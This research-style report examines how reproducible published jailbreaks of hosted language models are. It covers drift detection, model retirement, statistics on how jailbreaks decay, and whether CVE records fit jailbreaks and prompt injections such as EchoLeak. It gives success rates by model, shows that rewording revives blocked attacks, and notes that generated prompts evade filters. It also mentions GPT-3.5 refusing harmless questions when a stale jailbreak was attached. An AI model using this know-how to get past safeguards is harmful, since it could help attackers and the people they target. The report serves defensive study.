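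The test also had a better than even chance of detecting fine-tuning, which is extra training on new data, after 42 training steps. This held even when the new data was computer code and the control prompts were Wikipedia passages. Retraining a model to refuse an attack may also slightly change its ordinary writing, so jailbreak testers could use harmless prompts to detect the change. But the experiment used a model with 8 billion parameters, and a lighter adjustment to a much larger model might be harder to detect.

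In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model served by a particular company. Each check cost less than a dollar. The test flagged eleven endpoints as different from the weights Meta had released. With a 5% false alarm rate, it would flag one or two by chance. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than a completely different model would have been.

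#### Cheaper and continuous tests

Continuous monitoring costs more and produces more false alarms. A weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate has a 93% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reduces both problems by using log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its tokens. Some providers return these with the text, so the tester can read them instead of estimating them from many samples. The paper puts the cost at $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for Model Equality Testing.

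The method sends one query an hour and compares each window of 24 results with the one before. It reports a change only when the difference is at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. Even with that strict threshold, the researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints and seven providers. They asked two of the providers about the suspected changes. Both declined to give details, though Nebius AI said it makes changes regularly.

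This method isn't available for some of the most important systems. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return log probabilities, so outsiders have to compare the text it produces. *You've Changed* (2025) compares text by applying the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to simple features of the writing. The test finds the largest gap between a feature's cumulative distributions in two collections of text.

The paper also simulates changes that happen while the tester is still collecting outputs, by replacing a growing fraction of one model's texts with another's. Mixed samples make a change much harder to find. If a fraction $f$ of the later sample comes from the new system, the maximum mean discrepancy is multiplied by $f^2$, so a switch halfway through reduces it to a quarter of its full value. Testers should collect control outputs quickly and record the time of each one.

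#### What drift tests can miss

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, quantization, system prompt changes and further reinforcement learning among the possible changes to a served model. A tester can't learn from a positive change-detection result which of these happened, or whether it affected the attack. The test may detect that a provider switched to lower-precision arithmetic, even though the jailbreak works as well as before.

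A test that finds no change can also be wrong. If a change and no change seemed equally likely beforehand, and a test with 77% power finds no change, there is still about a one in five chance that the system changed. Tests that use Wikipedia passages also won't reveal a new safety classifier, because the passages contain nothing for it to block. Testers who want to detect changes to safeguards should add some harmless requests on sensitive topics that the system sometimes refuses.

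All these tests need a reference sample from the time of the original report, and nobody can collect one afterwards. The March tester would have had to save about 250 short control outputs along with the ten attack outputs. Few jailbreak reports include a sample like this, even though collecting one would probably cost less than the attack.

### Open weights

Most of these problems don't arise with open-weight models. The tester downloads the model's files and publishes a hash, a short code computed from their contents. If a second tester's files give the same hash, the weights are the same. No company can change or withdraw a copy that the tester keeps. The report still has to give the software version, numerical precision, system prompt and sampling settings, but the tester controls all of them.

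The hash identifies the system only if the tester runs the files. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which may compress or reconfigure them. Of the 37 suspected changes in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 34 affected open-weight models. The count depends on which endpoints the researchers tracked, so it doesn't show that companies change closed models less often. Testers who run a downloadable model through someone else's server give up the main advantage of open weights.

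Open models also can't replace hosted ones in research on commercial safeguards. Researchers can repeat an attack perfectly on an open model by itself and still learn little about whether it would get past a provider's classifiers and account monitoring.

### Access to retired models

Reports about a hosted model can't be checked after the provider retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the date in its name. OpenAI will shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, after 16 months, and the last GPT-4o snapshots listed for text on January 14, 2027. OpenAI gave three months' notice of that last date, although its stated minimum for generally available models is six months unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster schedule. Peer review can take a year, so some papers will describe models that readers can no longer test.

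The Scots Gaelic case is a good argument for keeping old models available. Souly and colleagues could show that the alarming GPT-4 output was empty only because they could still run the same dated version. If OpenAI had already retired it, the original example would probably have gone unchallenged. Researchers also need old models to show that a new model resists an attack better than its predecessor, since they have to run the same attack on both, with the same judge.

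Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It lists researchers' loss of access to models for "ongoing and comparative studies" as one of the downsides of retiring them. It has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point.

The main drawback of keeping old models available is the computing capacity they use, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring models. A large model occupies expensive chips even when few people use it. Old models also tend to have weaker defences and well-known jailbreaks, so keeping them open to everyone would help attackers as well as researchers. A provider would have to maintain classifiers for each model or accept more misuse.

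Limited access would avoid much of this. A provider could load an old model for a few days each quarter and let approved researchers send batches of requests, or run the requests itself and return the outputs. OpenAI already lets some developers arrange dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, but they have to go through its sales team, and academics may not be able to afford it. Google still runs its Gemini 2.5 models, but since September 18, 2026, it has limited them to people who used them in the past. A newcomer therefore can't use them to check someone else's result, though the original tester may still have access.

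Preserved weights would not be enough to reproduce every reported failure. They might reproduce the sycophancy in GPT-4o fairly well, because much of that failure came from training. But to rerun a jailbreak that got past a classifier, the provider would also need the classifier, its threshold and the system prompt from the day of the test. Those files take little storage, and a provider that already preserves weights could archive them with the weights.

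### Fields that identify the system

An outside tester can record most of what identifies a system, but has to do so at the time of the test.

| Field | Who can supply it |
|---|---|
| The exact model name in the request, and the name in the response | Tester |
| Platform, interface and interface version | Tester |
| Time of each attempt, with the time zone | Tester |
| Request identifier and backend fingerprint, where the response includes them | Tester |
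| Control outputs from the same day | Tester |
| File hash, software version and precision, for open weights | Tester |
| System prompt, tools and reasoning setting | Tester on a developer interface; only the provider for its own app |
| The snapshot behind an alias on that date | Provider, unless the response or documentation shows it |
| Whether a router or fallback chose another model | Provider, unless the response shows it |
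| Versions and thresholds of the classifiers | Provider only |
| Any restrictions or risk flags on the tester's account | Provider only |
| Dates of changes that the provider didn't announce | Provider only |

Attackers could use classifier details, so providers have a reason to keep them private. Providers could instead label each response with a meaningless code that changes whenever the safeguards change, much as OpenAI's fingerprint did for the backend. Outsiders would learn that the March and May systems differed without learning how. Until providers offer such a code, the request identifier is the most useful substitute, because a provider that keeps its logs can use it to look up the model and safeguards that handled the attempt.

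## How quickly documented attacks stop working

Decay is the fall in a documented attack's success rate as time passes and systems change. Even if the May tester had proved that the March jailbreak no longer worked, readers would still need to know why, because people say that an attack "stopped working" after four different events:

- The provider adds safeguards, such as a classifier, around a model that stays the same.
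- The provider points the same name at a different model.
- The provider releases a successor under a new name, and testers try the attack on that one. The original report is still right about the old model.
- The system comes to recognise the published wording, through training or a filter. The underlying weakness may remain, and a slightly different text may still exploit it.

A system's recognition of an attack's wording often overlaps with the other events, since a new classifier or model may have learned little beyond the text of a famous jailbreak. The published text fails the same way in all four cases, so a retester needs another test to tell them apart.

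| What happened | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| New safeguards around the same model | Run the attack on the same model without them, where someone offers it that way |
| New model behind the same name | Run the attack on the old dated snapshot |
| Successor model | Run the attack on both models with the same judge |
| Recognition of the wording | Attach the text to a harmless request, and try close rewordings |

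### Retests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) retested AIM, the jailbreak with the most user votes on a website that collected jailbreaks. They combined it with 100 sensitive questions, sent the resulting prompts to the March and June 2023 snapshots of two OpenAI models, and labelled the answers by hand. The table gives the share of questions that each snapshot answered directly.

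| Model | Plain questions, March | Plain questions, June | With AIM, March | With AIM, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21% | 5% | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2% | 8% | 100% | 96% |

The attack's success rate fell by more than half on GPT-4 but hardly at all on GPT-3.5, although the same company updated both models over the same three months. The fall on GPT-4 is far too large to be chance, but the four-point fall on GPT-3.5 could easily be. If four answers change at random between two runs, all four change in the same direction one time in eight.

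GPT-4 also answered fewer plain questions in June, so some of AIM's decline probably came from a stricter model rather than a defence against AIM. Compared with asking the questions plainly, the jailbreak raised the answer rate by 57 percentage points in March and 26 in June. Developers could still request both versions as dated snapshots, so the June results described a successor model and didn't make the March report wrong.

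Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreaks shared online between December 2022 and December 2023 for *Do Anything Now*. For their main test, they chose 55 from the 11 largest families and tried each on 390 questions, five times per question. They then repeated the test on later snapshots of GPT-3.5.

| GPT-3.5 snapshot | Plain questions | Average of the 55 jailbreaks | Best jailbreak |
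|---|---|---|---|
| March 1, 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 13, 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 6, 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The plain rate is high because the questions included topics such as political lobbying and financial advice, which the model often answered. On the November snapshot, adding a jailbreak made an answer much less likely than asking directly. The model refused harmless questions, such as a simple sum, when they were combined with a jailbreak that had stopped working. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. Whether the safeguard was a filter or new training, it was clearly reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question.

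The team then made small automated changes to the wording. The average success rate rose from 10.3% to between 27% and 39%, depending on the method, and the best result rose from 47.7% to 85.7% when they changed 10% of the words. An average jailbreak needed seven to ten rewordings to beat its earlier rate, so some of the improvement may come from the extra tries. Still, many of the attacks that seemed to have stopped working in November worked again after light editing.

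According to the paper's abstract, one of the most effective jailbreaks had been online for over 240 days. That is how long the text had been available, not how long it had worked, and nobody tested it throughout that period.

*Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) illustrates a related mistake. It compared successive versions of one jailbreak family and found that the newest succeeded in all 200 attempts, while older versions succeeded less often. It attributed the difference to OpenAI gradually blocking the older versions. That may be right, but they might also have been weaker from the start. A tester would need their success rates from when they were new to tell which explanation is correct.

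### Fortnightly tests in 2024

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the fullest series of retests in *JailbreakRadar*. They ran 12 attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 every two weeks from January 19 to August 30, 2024, for a total of 17 test dates. They requested both models by alias.

The GPT-3.5 alias pointed to the June 2023 snapshot until February 16, 2024, when OpenAI moved it to a January 2024 snapshot. Every attack except PAIR then succeeded less often. Jailbreaks written by people, including AIM, mostly stopped working, as did most attacks that disguise a request by encoding or translating it. PAIR, TAP and GPTFuzz, which generate their wording automatically, stayed fairly stable.

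The GPT-4 alias pointed to the same June 2023 snapshot throughout, and attacks on it remained about as effective over seven months, apart from small drops for two of them. An attack's age alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it still works.

Chu and colleagues saw small fluctuations even when the snapshot stayed the same, and suspected that OpenAI was still making minor updates. Random sampling could also explain the fluctuations. Twelve attacks over 17 dates give 192 comparisons between neighbouring dates for each model, and at the usual 5% threshold about ten of those would look like real changes by chance. The judge was also a hosted model, which the paper names only as `gpt-4-turbo`, so its verdicts may have shifted too.

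Together with the results of Shen and colleagues, these tests show that an attack can stop working at different times for different users of the same product. Most of the 55 jailbreaks failed on the GPT-3.5 snapshot of November 6, 2023, but the alias never pointed to that snapshot, so developers who used the alias kept getting the older, more vulnerable model for another three months.

Chu and colleagues also tested the effect of adding filters to models that didn't change. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta that looks for jailbreaks, stopped some attacks completely and barely affected others. These are average success rates across nine models:

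| Attack | No added filter | With Prompt Guard | With eight defences together |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 62% | 0% | 0% |
| LAA | 87% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR | 64% | 56% | 16% |
| TAP | 65% | 59% | 19% |
| DrAttack | 63% | 57% | 36% |

AIM and LAA use fixed, human-written templates, so their prompts resemble one another. The other three attacks produce more varied text. LAA was the strongest attack without a filter but one of the easiest for a filter to block, so a high success rate at publication doesn't predict that an attack will keep working for long. The team didn't measure how many harmless messages the filters would block, which a provider would need to know before leaving them on.

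An attack can also seem to have stopped working when the later test used a different product. In *Speak Out of Turn* (2024), multi-turn jailbreaks worked on Gemini Pro through the developer interface on February 14, 2024. A week later, the online version of Gemini blocked some of them. The paper suggests that Google's staff had noticed the problem, but the online version might already have blocked those attacks on February 14.

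### New attacks against an old detector

Attackers' methods change over time, as do providers' systems. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests, the share of jailbreaks it caught fell from 99.8% to 94.5%.

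These figures measure how the attacks changed, not whether they succeeded. The detector judged only the text of each request, so a jailbreak it missed in December might have failed on every model. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are also partly simulated. Piet and colleagues had no records of what attackers sent, so they drew these jailbreaks from 76 texts on a sharing website, according to each text's votes or how fast it was gaining them.

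Retraining the detector every week on its own labels kept the catch rate at 99.7% because popular jailbreaks changed slowly. Against two automated attacks that weren't in the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that led to harmful answers. A provider that retests only old jailbreaks could therefore see its results improve every month while new types of attack get through.

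### One 2025 prompt on 23 models

In September 2026 Rich Barton-Cooper published results for a universal jailbreak written in September 2025. Barton-Cooper has not released the prompt, which combines techniques others had already documented. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two to three hours, and confirming that it worked without adjustments on three of the four leading models of the time took about three days. Barton-Cooper had emailed SpaceXAI a year before publishing the results and received only an automated reply.

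The study covers 23 models from seven providers. Barton-Cooper sent each model 179 requests about cyberattacks and about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, with and without the jailbreak. Where possible, Barton-Cooper tested each model with reasoning set to high and with reasoning off or at its minimum. Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers using the scoring guide from Souly and colleagues, and only a perfect score counted as a success. Each model produced only one output per request in each condition.

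| Model | Success with little or no reasoning | Success with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | Not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 99.4% | 23.5% |
| Kimi K3 | About 20% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | About 100% | Not tested |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, cyber requests only | 26 of 29 | 19 of 29 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was vulnerable in every category, but much more vulnerable for cyberattacks than for the rest. Gemini 3.5 Flash was less vulnerable but still gave some full answers. The prompt got at least one full answer from 17 of the 21 models tested with little or no reasoning, and from 15 of the 21 tested with high reasoning. Some of these models are older than the prompt.

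Most of the study compares different models, not the same model on different dates. The fall from 100% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0% on newer Claude models is strong evidence that the successors resist this prompt better, but it doesn't show how long the prompt kept working on any one system. The reasoning setting also matters, since two people who tested Kimi K2.5 on the same day with different settings could report success rates 76 percentage points apart. A reader might mistake that gap for a fix.

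Barton-Cooper attributes the zeros for Claude to better training combined with external classifiers. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 returned nothing for about half of the requests, probably because a classifier blocked them. Haiku 4.5 always returned some text, so training alone may have been enough, although a classifier can also send back a short refusal.

Opus 4.6 answered 15 of the 179 plain requests, usually noting that the information was already public, but answered none with the jailbreak attached. In November 2023, GPT-3.5 had also answered fewer requests with a jailbreak attached. In both cases, the jailbreak text probably served as a warning sign. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in its written reasoning in at least 86% of cases, which supports this explanation.

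By the rule of three, a result of zero in 179 still allows a true success rate of up to about 1.7%, and it applies only to this wording. Barton-Cooper also tested versions of the prompt with one of its six components removed. Removing one component lowered success on Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 98 percentage points, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still complied 47% of the time. Removing a different component made no difference on any model tested. These tests didn't include the most recent models, so we don't know from this study whether a small change would make the attack work on them again.

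Only the Grok results include an earlier test for comparison. Between September and November 2025, Barton-Cooper found Grok 4 to be among the easiest models to break. In later testing, Grok models refused far more often, and Grok 4.5 gave only one partly complete harmful answer, to a cyber request. A new label for biological risk often appeared in the visible reasoning just before a refusal. SpaceXAI may have fixed this jailbreak, but it hasn't confirmed that. The 2025 tests were informal and produced no success rate to compare with the later one.

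### Attacks on the next generation

Fang and colleagues ran their 30 rebuilt attacks on several models with the same requests and judge. The average success rate was 74.5% on GPT-4o and 29.5% on GPT-5.1. Six attacks never succeeded on GPT-5.1, while JAIL-CON-CIT succeeded 94% of the time, so the average would be a bad forecast for any of these seven. The comparison is also somewhat biased against GPT-4o, because the original researchers had developed or tested many of the attacks on it.

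One of the six that failed is called AIM, but it is a different attack from the AIM that Chen and colleagues retested. Someone who has only the name could easily retest the wrong attack.

A jailbreak can also keep working on a model's successor. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own developer interface. The model refused every plain request about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. They then tried a jailbreak posted on social media for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2. It worked unchanged on every request and took about 15 minutes of effort. *Security Stress Test* doesn't give the number of requests, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 100% success rate, but the model clearly failed to block a publicly known attack.

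DeepSeek could add a filter to its own service, but it can't change the copies of the model that people have already downloaded. On a downloaded copy run with the same software and settings, the attack's success rate should not fall over time. A successor model with better defences protects only the people who switch to it, and an attacker can keep the old files.

### Comparing two dates

Before explaining a decline, a retester has to show that one happened. Shuffling the March and May outcomes put all three successes on the same date 21% of the time. Fisher's exact test calculates that probability directly:

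$$2\binom{10}{3}\Big/\binom{20}{3}=\frac{240}{1140}\approx 0.21$$

This p-value is well above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the comparison is inconclusive.

The number of attempts needed on each date depends on the size of the change. For true success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, a standard approximation is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% false alarm rate, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real change. The formula gives about 60 attempts per date for a fall from 30% to 10%, and about 290 for a fall from 30% to 20%. Fisher's test is slightly stricter and needs about 70 for the larger fall.

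The May tester couldn't add attempts to the March test. To make up for its small size, the tester would need about 27 failures in a row, and if the true rate had fallen to 10%, a run that long would occur only 6% of the time. When the original test is small, later testers can therefore detect a nearly complete fix but will usually miss a partial one.

These calculations apply to repeated attempts at one request. To compare an attack's performance on many requests, the tester should use the same requests on both dates and count those whose result changed. If the attack's effectiveness hasn't changed, a change from success to failure is as likely as the reverse. Suppose that 12 requests change and 10 of them go from success to failure. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is McNemar's test, which ignores requests with the same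 result on both dates because they contain no information about a change.

The retester also needs some comparisons that have nothing to do with the attack:

- Rerunning one version shows how much its answers vary anyway. When Chen and colleagues put the same opinion survey to GPT-3.5 twice, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed. Between the two versions, 27% did.
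- Plain requests show whether the model has become stricter in general.
- Scoring the saved March outputs again alongside the new ones removes any difference between an old judge and a new one.
- An open-weight model on the tester's own hardware should give about the same success rate on both dates. If it doesn't, something in the tester's procedure has probably changed.

### When exactly did it stop?

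Even a clear fall in success rate shows only roughly when an attack stopped working. If it worked in March and failed in May, it stopped working at some point in between, which statisticians call interval censoring. If an attack still works at its last test, its lifetime is right-censored, meaning that we know only its minimum length.

Tests often show only that an attack stopped working between two dates, which is called interval censoring, so an estimated half-life can easily reflect the testing schedule. The simplest model assumes that every attack has the same constant risk $\lambda$ of being stopped each month. The share still working after $t$ months is then $S(t)=e^{-\lambda t}$, and the half-life is $\ln 2/\lambda$. The best estimate of $\lambda$ maximises the likelihood. An attack that last worked at time $a$ and had failed by time $b$ contributes $S(a)-S(b)$ to the likelihood, and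 one that still worked when last tested at time $c$ contributes $S(c)$.

Suppose ten attacks all work on publication and all fail at the first retest six months later. The likelihood is

$$\left(1-e^{-6\lambda}\right)^{10}$$

This keeps rising as $\lambda$ increases, so the best-fitting half-life is zero. A tester might avoid that absurd answer by assuming each attack stopped working halfway through the interval, which gives a typical lifetime of three months. If the first retest had come after one month and all ten had failed, the same assumption would have given two weeks.

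More frequent tests narrow the interval, but they don't make the failures independent. Most of the declines that Chu and colleagues recorded on GPT-3.5 happened at once, when OpenAI moved the alias. If one update stops ten attacks, they provide little more information about timing than one attack would. A half-life calculated from such attacks would mostly measure how often OpenAI changed the model.

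### Which attacks get a second test

The attacks people retest are rarely a random sample. People retest famous attacks more often, and developers have the most reason to block those. Someone may also retest an attack because of a rumour that it has stopped working, while an attack that surprisingly still works is more newsworthy. The DeepSeek result is important, but it stood out because the attack still worked, so nobody can use it to estimate how often attacks usually survive.

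Publishing only the best result can also inflate the original success rate. If a researcher tries 20 attacks ten times each, and every attack has a true success rate of 30%, there is a 62% chance that at least one succeeds six times or more. A second team that repeats an attack published at 60% will then get about 30% on average, and the attack will seem to have become half as effective although nothing has changed.

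Barton-Cooper's prompt was selected in a similar way, since it had already worked on three of four leading models before the larger study. Any later group of models was therefore likely to look somewhat more resistant. This selection can't explain a fall from 100% to 0%, but it is a reason not to treat one successful prompt as typical of jailbreaks in general. *Do Anything Now* has a more representative sample. Shen and colleagues tested the earliest, latest, most central and two random jailbreaks from each of the large families, plus 129 from smaller ones. Three of those 129 still succeeded more than 80% of the time on the November snapshot.

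### Attacks that come back

Using a half-life also means assuming that an attack that has stopped working will not work again. Providers sometimes restore an earlier version of a model, and a later version can lose a defence. Small changes in wording revived many of the attacks on GPT-3.5, so a report has to define what it counts as the same attack.

A filter can stop an attack that is one exact text in a day, but a method that writes new text for each target may keep working despite many such filters. On GPT-3.5, AIM, a fixed prompt, mostly stopped working in February 2024, while PAIR, which generates new prompts, didn't decline. Averaging their lifetimes would make no sense because they are different kinds of attack.

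To find out whether the weakness remains, a retester should choose a set of rewordings before starting and send the original text as many times as the rewordings. The tester can keep the rewordings private but should report how many they tried and how many worked.

### No defensible half-life

This evidence does not support a general half-life for jailbreaks. Attacks on an unchanged GPT-4 snapshot hardly weakened in seven months, most attacks on GPT-3.5 weakened with a single update, and a public jailbreak worked just as well on one DeepSeek model as on its predecessor. Any single figure would depend mainly on the choice of providers and attacks.

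Narrower claims that specify the attacks, the model and the versions are defensible. For example, 39 of the 55 jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues tested had success rates below 10% on the November 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5, whereas all 55 had averaged 67% on the June snapshot. These figures don't show how long a jailbreak keeps working, because the 55 texts had different creation dates.

To estimate lifetimes properly, researchers would have to register a group of attacks when they are published and commit to retesting all of them, including the obscure ones. They would test each attack on the original snapshot, the alias and the provider's newest model. With 60 attempts on each of the three every month, a year of testing would take 2,160 attempts per attack, not counting rewordings or plain requests. Researchers could then plot a separate survival curve for each provider and type of attack.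 FAR.AI plans to keep its leaderboard up to date, which could show how the cost of breaking the leading models changes. But if each round uses newly assembled jailbreaks, the leaderboard won't show how long the old ones last.

Individual reports can still record decay by giving the date of the last test in which an attack succeeded and the date of the first later test that found a clear decline, rather than marking the attack as "working" or "fixed". Each date needs the number of attempts and successes, the exact model name and the wording used.

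## What carries over from software vulnerability records

A jailbreak record could list which versions an attack worked on and when it stopped working, in much the same way that the CVE catalogue has tracked software flaws since 1999. But CVE rules were designed for software whose released versions stay the same and whose bugs testers can usually trigger on demand, so some parts of a CVE record fit jailbreaks much better than others.

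### How a flaw gets a CVE record

The CVE Program relies on CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that it authorises to assign identifiers and publish records. Many are software makers that cover their own products. Others include research groups, bug bounty companies and national response teams. They all follow the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), whose latest version took effect on August 25.

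A researcher who wants an identifier must first ask the CNA whose scope fits best, usually the maker of the product. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or doesn't reply within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability and, if so, has another CNA assign the identifier. If the flaw isn't public and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the researcher has to use the dispute procedure.

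The record has to name at least one product that is or might be affected, give the type or cause of the weakness, describe it in prose and link to at least one public source about it. Each product is marked as affected, unaffected or unknown. The record should also list the fixed versions, and the CNA should update it when a fix comes out. The record doesn't have to state how often an attack succeeds or how many times anyone tried it. The CNA needs "reasonable evidence" that the vulnerability exists, but it doesn't have to publish how to trigger it.

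CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign separate identifiers to vulnerabilities that are "independently fixable", meaning that someone could fix one without fixing the other. If a CNA can't tell whether they are, the vulnerabilities share an identifier. Products that contain the same vulnerable code also share one, while products with similar flaws in separate code get separate identifiers. A CNA can later merge records, split them, or reject one that turns out to be a duplicate or not a vulnerability.

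Anyone can dispute a record, though the parties should first try to settle the matter between themselves. A CNA that marks a record as disputed must explain why, and programme members who display the record must include the explanation.

### Applying the rules to a jailbreak

A CVE record can identify an affected product by date instead of by version number, which customers of a hosted model often can't see. A special tag marks records in which every known affected product exists only as a hosted service. A record of the March jailbreak could therefore list the model as affected on the day of the test. For May, the status would be "unknown", since ten failures didn't show that anything had changed. Under the rules, CNAs should resolve an unknown status within a reasonable time, which for a jailbreak would require more attempts or an answer from the provider.

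A reproducible trigger is harder to provide. If the March attack's true success rate is 30%, someone at the provider who tries it three times has about a one-in-three chance of seeing it fail every time. A flaw that appears only some of the time can still be recorded, because some ordinary software bugs also appear only occasionally, for example when two processes run in the wrong order. But the record should include how often the flaw appears.

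The rule for counting vulnerabilities is hard to apply to jailbreaks because it relies on discrete fixes. Suppose someone submits a thousand rewordings of one jailbreak. If the provider blocks exact texts, it can fix each rewording separately, but if it trains the model to refuse the underlying request, one change may stop them all. The rule would suggest a thousand records in the first case and one in the second, so the count would depend on how the provider fixes the problem, which outsiders usually don't know. The fallback rule, to use one identifier when in doubt, is sensible here.

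Partial fixes cause a similar problem. When a fix leaves some of the weakness in place, a CNA may reopen the existing record or assign a new identifier. This judgement call is occasional for software but would be constant for jailbreaks, because rewording an attack so often makes it work again.

Responsibility can also be split among a company that develops the model, another that writes the system prompt, and a third that hosts the service. A single prompt can work on models from competing developers, as Barton-Cooper's did. Since those developers presumably don't share code, CNAs would normally give each one's product a separate identifier. That is reasonable because each developer has to make its own fix, but someone still has to tell all of them about the prompt.

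The dispute process carries over with almost no changes. If the Scots Gaelic attack on GPT-4 had been given a record, that record could have been marked "disputed" after the later rerun. Readers would then have seen the claim and the objection together, without having to find a second paper.

### Where prompt-based flaws do get identifiers

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, has the identifier CVE-2025-32711. It allowed prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. The attacker could hide them in an email to an employee, and Copilot might later follow them and leak the organisation's data without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

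The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), a public collection of AI failures, has other examples. The first 58 reports for 2026 in AVID's *Database* all have CVE numbers in their titles, and two of them involve prompt injection. In one, a malicious document could make the agent in Cursor, an AI code editor, write files to the user's computer. In the other, prompt injection let an attacker run code through a plugin for the program gpt_academic. The next 66 reports cover 63 jailbreaks and three prompt injections, and none has a CVE number in its title.

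An attack made of ordinary words can therefore qualify. EchoLeak and the two AVID cases have identifiers because the words led to a data leak or an unauthorised action on a computer, which are familiar security failures. A chatbot that explains how to make a weapon may endanger people outside the system, but it doesn't expose its user's files or damage the provider's servers.

The CVE definition of a vulnerability covers harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability, and has a broader clause about violating an "explicit or implicit security policy". Whether a jailbreak fits depends on whether a provider's ban on weapons advice counts as a security policy or only as a rule about content, and the wording could support either reading.

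### The dispute over CVEs for models

This dispute predates ChatGPT. The Software Engineering Institute's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) is a set of slides on what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE identifiers. Early practice was inconsistent, and the paper by Cattell and colleagues gives two examples from around 2019. One flaw, which got a CVE, let attackers build a copy of the security company Proofpoint's machine-learning model from the scores it returned. The other was a way to bypass Cylance's malware detector. It never got a CVE, although CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a note about it.

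NVIDIA argues against CVEs for models by comparing models to databases. In an SQL injection attack, a website passes a visitor's text to its database without cleaning it, which lets the visitor extract private data. The fault lies with the website, because the database only runs the query it receives. NVIDIA argues that, in the same way, a model that answers a hostile prompt is applying its training, and the application around it should have controlled access or caught the prompt.

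The company proposes two questions for deciding whether to give a model a CVE. The first is whether the model failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether an identifier for that particular model would help users find and fix the problem, or would only repeat that all models are vulnerable to this kind of attack. The company expects the answers to count against a CVE in almost every case.

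The database comparison has a weakness, because web developers have a dependable way to keep a visitor's text separate from their database commands, but nobody has an equally dependable way to use a language model. This difference matters under the CVE rules. If there is a secure way to use a component, each application that fails to use it gets its own identifier; otherwise, the component gets a single identifier that covers them all. NVIDIA's position therefore depends on application developers being able to contain jailbreaks with access controls and filters. The results on universal jailbreaks suggest that only some of them can.

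Critics can also reply that providers often patch deployed systems. Anthropic's August update to Claude Fable 5's biology classifier looks much like a security patch. A record could also help users choose a version. For Barton-Cooper's jailbreak, an entry that listed Claude 3.7 Sonnet as affected and Claude Haiku 4.5 as unaffected would give a business a specific reason to upgrade. That is the kind of help NVIDIA asks about in its second question.

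NVIDIA's argument is also narrower than its title suggests, because under it an application could still receive a CVE. For ChatGPT or Claude, the argument mostly affects whether the CVE is filed against the app or the model.

A bigger obstacle is the rule that CNAs should not normally treat a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability, which the CVE Program clarified in its August revision. A safety classifier is a detection technique that everyone expects to miss some attacks, so most jailbreaks that get past one would fall under this rule. The rule has exceptions for fundamentally ineffective techniques and for specific implementation faults. If a provider forgot to run its classifier on one of its interfaces, for example, that would be a good candidate for a CVE.

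Other rules leave some room for jailbreaks. A CNA may not refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI. It should usually accept a maker's own judgement that a vulnerability exists, and if it can't reach a clear decision, it should assign an identifier. If people come to agree about a "vulnerability-like" issue, the programme has to consider changing its rules. A developer could therefore make a serious case for assigning CVEs to universal jailbreaks in its own products.

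The largest developers haven't shown much interest so far. OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, but its assignment policy excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and ways around its content rules (OpenAI, 2025). It also generally reserves no identifiers for problems on its own servers, which would exclude a ChatGPT jailbreak even if the company regarded it as a vulnerability. This second exclusion is OpenAI's choice, since the CVE rules allow records for flaws that the maker fixes on its own servers, and Microsoft issued one for EchoLeak.

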